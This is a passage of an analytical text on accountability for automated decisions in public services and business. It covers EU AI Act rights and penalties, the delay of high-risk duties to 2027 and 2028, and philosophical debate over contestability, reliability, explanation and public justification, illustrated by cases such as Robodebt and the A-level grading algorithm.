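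These amounts apply to breaches of the duties in Article 26, but not to breaches of the duties to assess impacts and provide explanations. Member states must set penalties for all breaches of the Act, so they would have to decide the penalty for an agency that ignored Ruiz's request for an explanation. They also decide whether, and to what extent, authorities can fine public bodies. In a country that exempted public bodies, the agency could misuse the model without being fined, even if the company that sold it faced a large fine. Article 99 does not provide compensation for Ruiz, whether or not the agency is fined.

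### Explaining the calculation and justifying the system

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design about how explaining decisions in public services relates to contesting them. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. They then considered a French system for detecting welfare fraud from the perspectives of the agency and of a fictional claimant flagged by the system.

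From the interviews, Schmude and colleagues distinguish descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which justify its rules and its use. They also distinguish individual challenges from collective ones, and court cases from alternatives such as mediation or an ombudsman. Someone flagged because of a wrong income figure needs a descriptive explanation and a quick correction. Claimants who think the system unfairly targets poor families need the agency to justify the system, and will probably have to act together.

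Under Article 86, Ruiz mainly gets a description. Article 27 comes closer to a justification, because the agency has to consider whom the system might harm, but that assessment goes to an authority rather than to Ruiz. One of the experts observed that a descriptive explanation does not show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

The experts thought neither explanations nor individual challenges would help much if the policy itself was unfair. Some also worried that an agency with a good complaints process would receive more complaints than it could handle. One expert who had helped draw up the EU's earlier ethical guidelines admitted that the group had included explainability although it "wasn't really possible 100%". Schmude and colleagues recommend public deliberation about a system's design, and control by regulators combined with direct challenges by the people affected.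 They recruited the experts partly through their own networks, and the interviews recorded specialists' expectations without testing how well any of these measures work.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its plan to simplify EU digital law (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

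EU lawmakers justified the delay mainly by pointing to the lack of technical standards. When a provider follows the official standards, authorities presume that it complies with the requirements those standards cover. Without them, each provider must work out for itself what "effective" oversight means. The standards were still late in July 2026, as were guidance and the setting up of national authorities. Lawmakers thought keeping the original date would raise costs considerably.

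The Commission must issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' duties. It has until 1 August 2027 to explain how the Act fits with product safety law. Its guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has already published advice on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

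Some critics think the amendment did too little for business. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU gained time without fixing excessive demands on high-risk systems. The amendment did relax one general duty, which required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for trained overseers in Article 26 remains, but doesn't apply yet.

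The delay also makes it uncertain which rights applicants have now. The articles on complaints and explanations have formally applied since August 2026, because the postponement does not cover them. But Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An agency could therefore argue that Ruiz has no right to an explanation under the Act until December 2027.

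She might have to wait longer if the agency already uses the system by then. The Act generally exempts older high-risk systems unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Replacing the underlying language model might count as a significant change and require compliance sooner. Private companies have no such deadline, so a bank that starts using a credit model in November 2027 could keep it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly.

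## Rival answers to which properties are needed

The AI Act requires logs, human oversight and explanations, so its drafters never had to decide which of them would be enough alone. Philosophers and legal scholars disagree about this. Some hold that people don't need to understand a system if they can challenge its decisions, or if it has proved reliable. Others consider explanations essential but disagree about whether organisations owe them to the applicant or to the public.

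### Challenging a decision without understanding it

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial intelligence and the value of transparency*, tentatively proposes contestability as a substitute for understanding. People want to understand a system largely because they want its decisions to be fair and accurate. Machine learning systems are often impossible to understand, and organisations use them partly because nobody knew beforehand which facts mattered. But a person can show that a decision is wrong without knowing how the system reached it, so a right to challenge decisions can also promote fairness and accuracy.

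Nick van Terheyden's dispute with Cigna fits this argument. He got his vitamin D test paid for because an outside doctor read his medical records, and nobody had to explain Cigna's software to him.

Walmsley describes three ways to build in such challenges. A person can have the power to overrule the output, developers can ask users what they consider fair, or the system can treat each challenge as a sign of error and learn from it, as a music service learns from the songs a listener dislikes. Walmsley admits a weakness in the comparison, since the listener and the music service want the same thing but a defendant and the state do not. Such a system would also learn the wrong lesson when people don't appeal. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal. At that rate, a system that wrongly refused 200 people would receive 10 appeals and might treat the other 190 refusals as correct.

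More basically, people need some reason to suspect a mistake before they can contest a decision. Van Terheyden knew that the test had confirmed a deficiency, but a Houston teacher whose rating was wrong because of a typing error in another class had no such fact to start from. Walmsley accepts that bias in a single decision is hard to confirm, since the organisation can usually offer a plausible defence. Walmsley also accepts that nobody can sensibly trade fairness against accuracy without knowing how much a characteristic such as race contributes to the decision. Contestability can therefore replace understanding only when the error is visible from outside the system.

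### Relying on a system because it works

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a scientist is justified in believing the output of an opaque program if the program is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true outputs. This view is called computational reliabilism. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the program's inner workings and includes technical tests, the use of established knowledge in building the program, and other researchers' scrutiny of its results.

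Durán argues that high accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a program on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on randomly labelled photographs, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original set. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably call a person a criminal on this basis, because the program used nothing researchers know about crime, including its dependence on laws and social conditions.

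Robodebt failed in a similar way: its arithmetic was accurate, but the result was not income as the law defined it.

Durán writes about science, and the argument is weaker for decisions about people. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, considers the common claim that a patient would choose the treatment that works best even if nobody could explain it. He replies that the patient can rely on clinical trials, has good reason to trust the doctor, and wants the same result as the doctor. These conditions often don't hold elsewhere. A bank cannot test its refusals the way researchers test a drug, and an insurer may save money by refusing a claim that its customer wants paid.

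Where the conditions do hold, as they may for well-tested software that reads lung samples, reliability is a good reason to use a system nobody can survey. But a system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, whose outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the local doctors' best diagnosis only some of the time. Even a reliable system that is right in 95 per cent of 10,000 cases gets 500 wrong, and the people affected can't tell from its overall record that their own results were wrong.

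### A right to explanation

People cannot realistically avoid courts, welfare agencies or lenders. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that such institutions are fair only if people can influence their rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. Opaque rules prevent this. Explanations make it possible without unreasonably burdening institutions, so people have a right to them.

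Planning and challenging require different explanations. To plan, a borrower needs to know what generally makes people better able to repay, which may differ from what would change one model's output. To challenge a refusal, the borrower needs to know the rule and the main reasons for having that rule.

Stewart's 2026 proposal, which would let people submit test queries to a model, gives priority to evidence instead. Vredenburgh doubts that evidence is enough for people without expert help. Kyle Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on an employer's personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination, but most applicants don't have a parent with that expertise. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful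 sign of it.

Each side is right about some cases. In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old's score jumped when she changed her graduation year, so she could see what was wrong without being told the employer's reasons. Dora Lind only needed to see the false debt. People need reasons when the facts are correct and the question is why those facts should count.

One objection to a right to explanation is that most people couldn't use the explanation they received. A simple explanation may leave out whatever went wrong, only specialists may understand a detailed one, and writing a separate one for each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that organisations should describe their rules in outline and give people free access to experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices citing "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could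 tell them which document or signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could.

Vredenburgh argues that the cost is tolerable because many existing laws already require explanations, but does not estimate what the experts would cost. Rudin's interpretable models would reduce the need for those experts. If no adequate explanation is possible, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque systems for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or withhold entitlements, when the systems leave people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. For benefits such as jobs, a more abstract explanation might be enough if it leaves applicants equally well placed.

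### Publishing what a system is for

An applicant can know exactly why a bank refused her and still not know whether the bank's rule is a good one. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) want organisations to publish the system's goals, how its designers made those goals measurable, how well the system performs, and proof that the organisation applies it consistently.

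In their example, a stadium uses facial recognition to keep out terrorists. The designers might treat admitting a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan as equally bad. Once they publish this choice, security experts can object that admitting a terrorist is far worse, even if they don't know how the software compares faces. Publishing such choices would have forced Robodebt's designers to admit that they calculated income in a fortnight by dividing a year's income by 26.

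Loi and colleagues draw on the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, who argued in 2018 that no system is wholly beyond understanding, because its makers can explain what they designed it to do, how they did so and why they chose that design over another. If so, inscrutability is a choice by those who build or buy the system. SAS and Northpointe plainly made that choice when they kept their formulas secret for commercial reasons. The claim is less obvious for a language model, whose designers may know its purpose and still be unable to tell Ana Ruiz whether an old email decided her case. But the benefits agency chose that kind of model for hardship grants and could have chosen another.

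Loi and colleagues also defend the stronger claim that all of a system's decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions, if its goals are justifiable, it achieves them well enough and the organisation applies it consistently. They adapt this from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people's economic shares are just if they result from just institutions. A person who asks for an exception wants something that would defeat the system if everyone got it. For instance, a hospital that allocates scarce treatment by lottery cannot exempt the head physician's son.

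Consistency still leaves room for contesting a decision. Correcting Lind's file would not be an exception, since a bank that scores her on someone else's debt has not applied its rule to her at all. Ines Varga's permanent employment contract, for which the bank's form had no field, is a harder case. If a reviewer counts it in her favour, consistency requires the bank to count such contracts for everyone, including people who never complained. Consistency is then a reason to extend the result of a successful challenge to others, as the Australian department should have done after losing at the tribunal.

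### Answering to the public

Lazar argues that explanations are needed mainly because automated systems give some people power over others. Such power needs proper rules and authorisation from the political community. The community can check for both only if those in power can explain how they decide, so they owe explanations to the public as well as to the people affected. Lazar imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record. None of the constables could show that they had a right to give orders, even if the town had meant to grant it.

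If publishing the details would help people cheat, Lazar would let elected representatives receive them in confidence. But representatives also need some way to check what officials tell them. Cabinet approved Robodebt, for example, on the basis of a proposal that concealed the averaging.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that explanations meant to empower individuals can make them more dependent. Suppose a child protection agency tells a mother that its algorithm would rate her child as safe if she moved house. She has little choice but to follow advice she cannot examine. Publishing technical details also makes people depend on experts who can interpret them and who often work for the company that built the system. Pamuk wants officials to justify the system as a whole in public, including what it optimises and who gains and loses from it.

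Her best example is the algorithm that the British government used to set A-level grades, which largely decide university places, after cancelling the exams because of the pandemic. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools fared worst. Telling each student how to get a better grade would not have addressed the unfairness between schools. The government instead had to explain that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results close to past averages. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

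Pamuk says this algorithm met the standards Lazar proposes, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. The public condemned it for failing a political standard, fairness between state and private schools. The two philosophers therefore disagree about where the standards should come from. Lazar relies mainly on established principles of proper procedure, and Pamuk on standards that citizens debate among themselves.

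Public argument can fail too. Robodebt's income averaging went on for almost three years after newspapers began reporting wrong debts. Families of exam students may have been harder to ignore than people on benefits. Pamuk accepts that public justification works only with a critical audience and effective ways to sanction officials.

She and Vredenburgh also disagree about whether experts are a remedy or a new source of power. Much depends on who employs the experts. The Houston teachers' own expert could not reproduce their ratings, which helped their case, but an expert from SAS would have had little reason to report that failure.

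### Whether machines face a double standard

Some philosophers think critics demand more of software than of people. Courts accept a judge's written reasons even though they are incomplete. On this view, a list of the main factors and their weights explains a software decision as well as a judge's reasons explain a ruling, and requiring inspection of the software's inner workings could keep more accurate systems out of use. The standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or software makes the decision.

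Lazar replies that explanations in institutions mostly concern what evidence the decision-maker used, which procedure applied, whether similar people were treated alike, and who had authority to decide. An official can answer these questions without knowing how their own brain reached the decision, and an organisation can answer them about its software. The double-standard argument therefore works against requiring people to understand every parameter of a model, but it does not justify missing records or secret rules.

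Pamuk also argues that a parent can reason with a caseworker but not with an algorithm, and that when people change their behaviour to suit an algorithm, its predictions become more accurate, which makes the algorithm harder to reform.

The double standard sometimes favors software over human judgment. In Arkansas, the federal Medicaid agency ruled out nurses' discretion as subjective, even though the software made mistakes.

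### Professionals who question their tools

Doctors and lawyers remain responsible for decisions they make with software. *Shaping Our Tools* (Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, 2020) argues that explanations alone do not equip them for this. Predictive software takes its rules from data instead of from experts, and those rules may be hidden and can change over time. If a model uses 500 features to estimate a patient's risk of breast cancer, the doctor would learn almost nothing from a list of all 500. The paper therefore recommends tools that professionals can question and challenge while they work. For lawyers who use software to search documents for a lawsuit, it recommends such tools over relying on costly legal remedies after something has gone wrong.

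This kind of challenge differs from a patient's appeal, and a hospital could provide either without the other. It also depends on how well professionals use the opportunity. In the dermatology trial, many physicians gave up a correct answer even though they could check the model's sources. Designers could still use a record of professionals' disagreements to find where a tool goes wrong, which they cannot do with a signature on a finished decision.

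### One rejection, judged by each view

Several of these positions are compatible because they answer different questions. For example, suppose hiring software misread Helen Marsh's CV as showing a nine-year gap. The software may read nearly all CVs correctly, which could satisfy Durán. The employer may have published its aims and results and treated everyone alike, as Loi and colleagues ask. No group has suffered, so the kind of public debate Pamuk wants would probably never reveal the mistake. Marsh still has a good complaint, and Walmsley and Vredenburgh conflict over what she needs to pursue it. She cannot complain until she learns about the gap, so the right to challenge requires at least some information. But she needs to see the entry itself, and the employer's reasons for caring about career gaps would not help her.

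Now suppose the gap is real, because Marsh spent nine years caring for her parents. A test query could show that the gap lowered her score, but the score would be correct by the employer's rule. She would need the employer's reasons for penalising gaps, and an auditor would need to find out whether people with gaps do the job worse. If they do, and the rule is lawful, the remaining question is whether society should let employers penalise people for caring for relatives, which is the kind of question Pamuk wants citizens to settle.

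### How challenges and audits relate to approval and penalty

Challenges and audits produce information about a system's mistakes. People can act on that information by approving or rejecting a decision before it takes effect, or by imposing a penalty afterwards. One of these arrangements sometimes depends on another or tests how well it works, and occasionally can replace it.

| | Is it a precondition? | Does it check quality? | Can it be a substitute? |
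|---|---|---|---|
| A challenge, in relation to approval | No, since approval comes first | Yes, it can bring facts the overseer never saw | Only if a later reversal can undo the harm |
| An audit, in relation to approval | Yes, if overseers are to know how far to trust the system | Yes, by sampling the decisions they approved | Sometimes, if decisions need little discretion |
| A challenge, in relation to penalty | No, a regulator can investigate without one | Yes, repeated complaints suggest that a penalty has not worked | No, the organisation can lose one case and carry on |
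| An audit, in relation to penalty | Often, if the fault is a pattern across many cases | Yes, a later audit can show whether conduct improved | No, an organisation can publish bad results and carry on |

Dependence also runs in the other direction, because a challenge achieves nothing unless someone has the authority to reverse the decision. Vredenburgh adds that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal without an appeals process, and that an appeals process is useless to those who don't know whether to appeal. Penalties can help enforce such rights, as with the daily penalty that the Dutch court attached to Uber's duty to explain.

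Whether a later challenge can replace prior approval depends on whether the harm can be undone. An insurer can repay the full cost of van Terheyden's test, but nobody can later provide the care that a disabled person has already gone without. Decisions such as cutting care hours need a proper review before they take effect, or at least a rule that care continues until the appeal is over.

An audit can replace case-by-case approval only if the remaining errors are rare and people can still get them corrected. Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide alone when the decision needs little discretion. But an official deciding on a hardship grant cannot learn from an audit of past cases whether Ruiz's circumstances justify an exception.

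Penalties might make approval unnecessary by giving an organisation a reason to prevent mistakes, but only if someone discovers those mistakes. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals a year, of which 1,000 are wrong. A proper review would prevent the wrong ones and cost €50 per refusal, or €500,000 in total. If only 5 per cent of the wrongly refused patients appeal, 50 mistakes come to light, and the penalty for each would have to exceed €10,000 to make reviewing cheaper. If an audit established all 1,000 mistakes, a penalty of just over €500 each would be enough. In practice, both penalties would have to be higher, because the insurer also keeps the money it should have paid out.

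Badly designed penalties can weaken audits. In New York, an employer can be worse off publishing a poor impact ratio than publishing nothing. To reverse that, the city would have to detect missing audits and penalise employers more heavily for withholding results.
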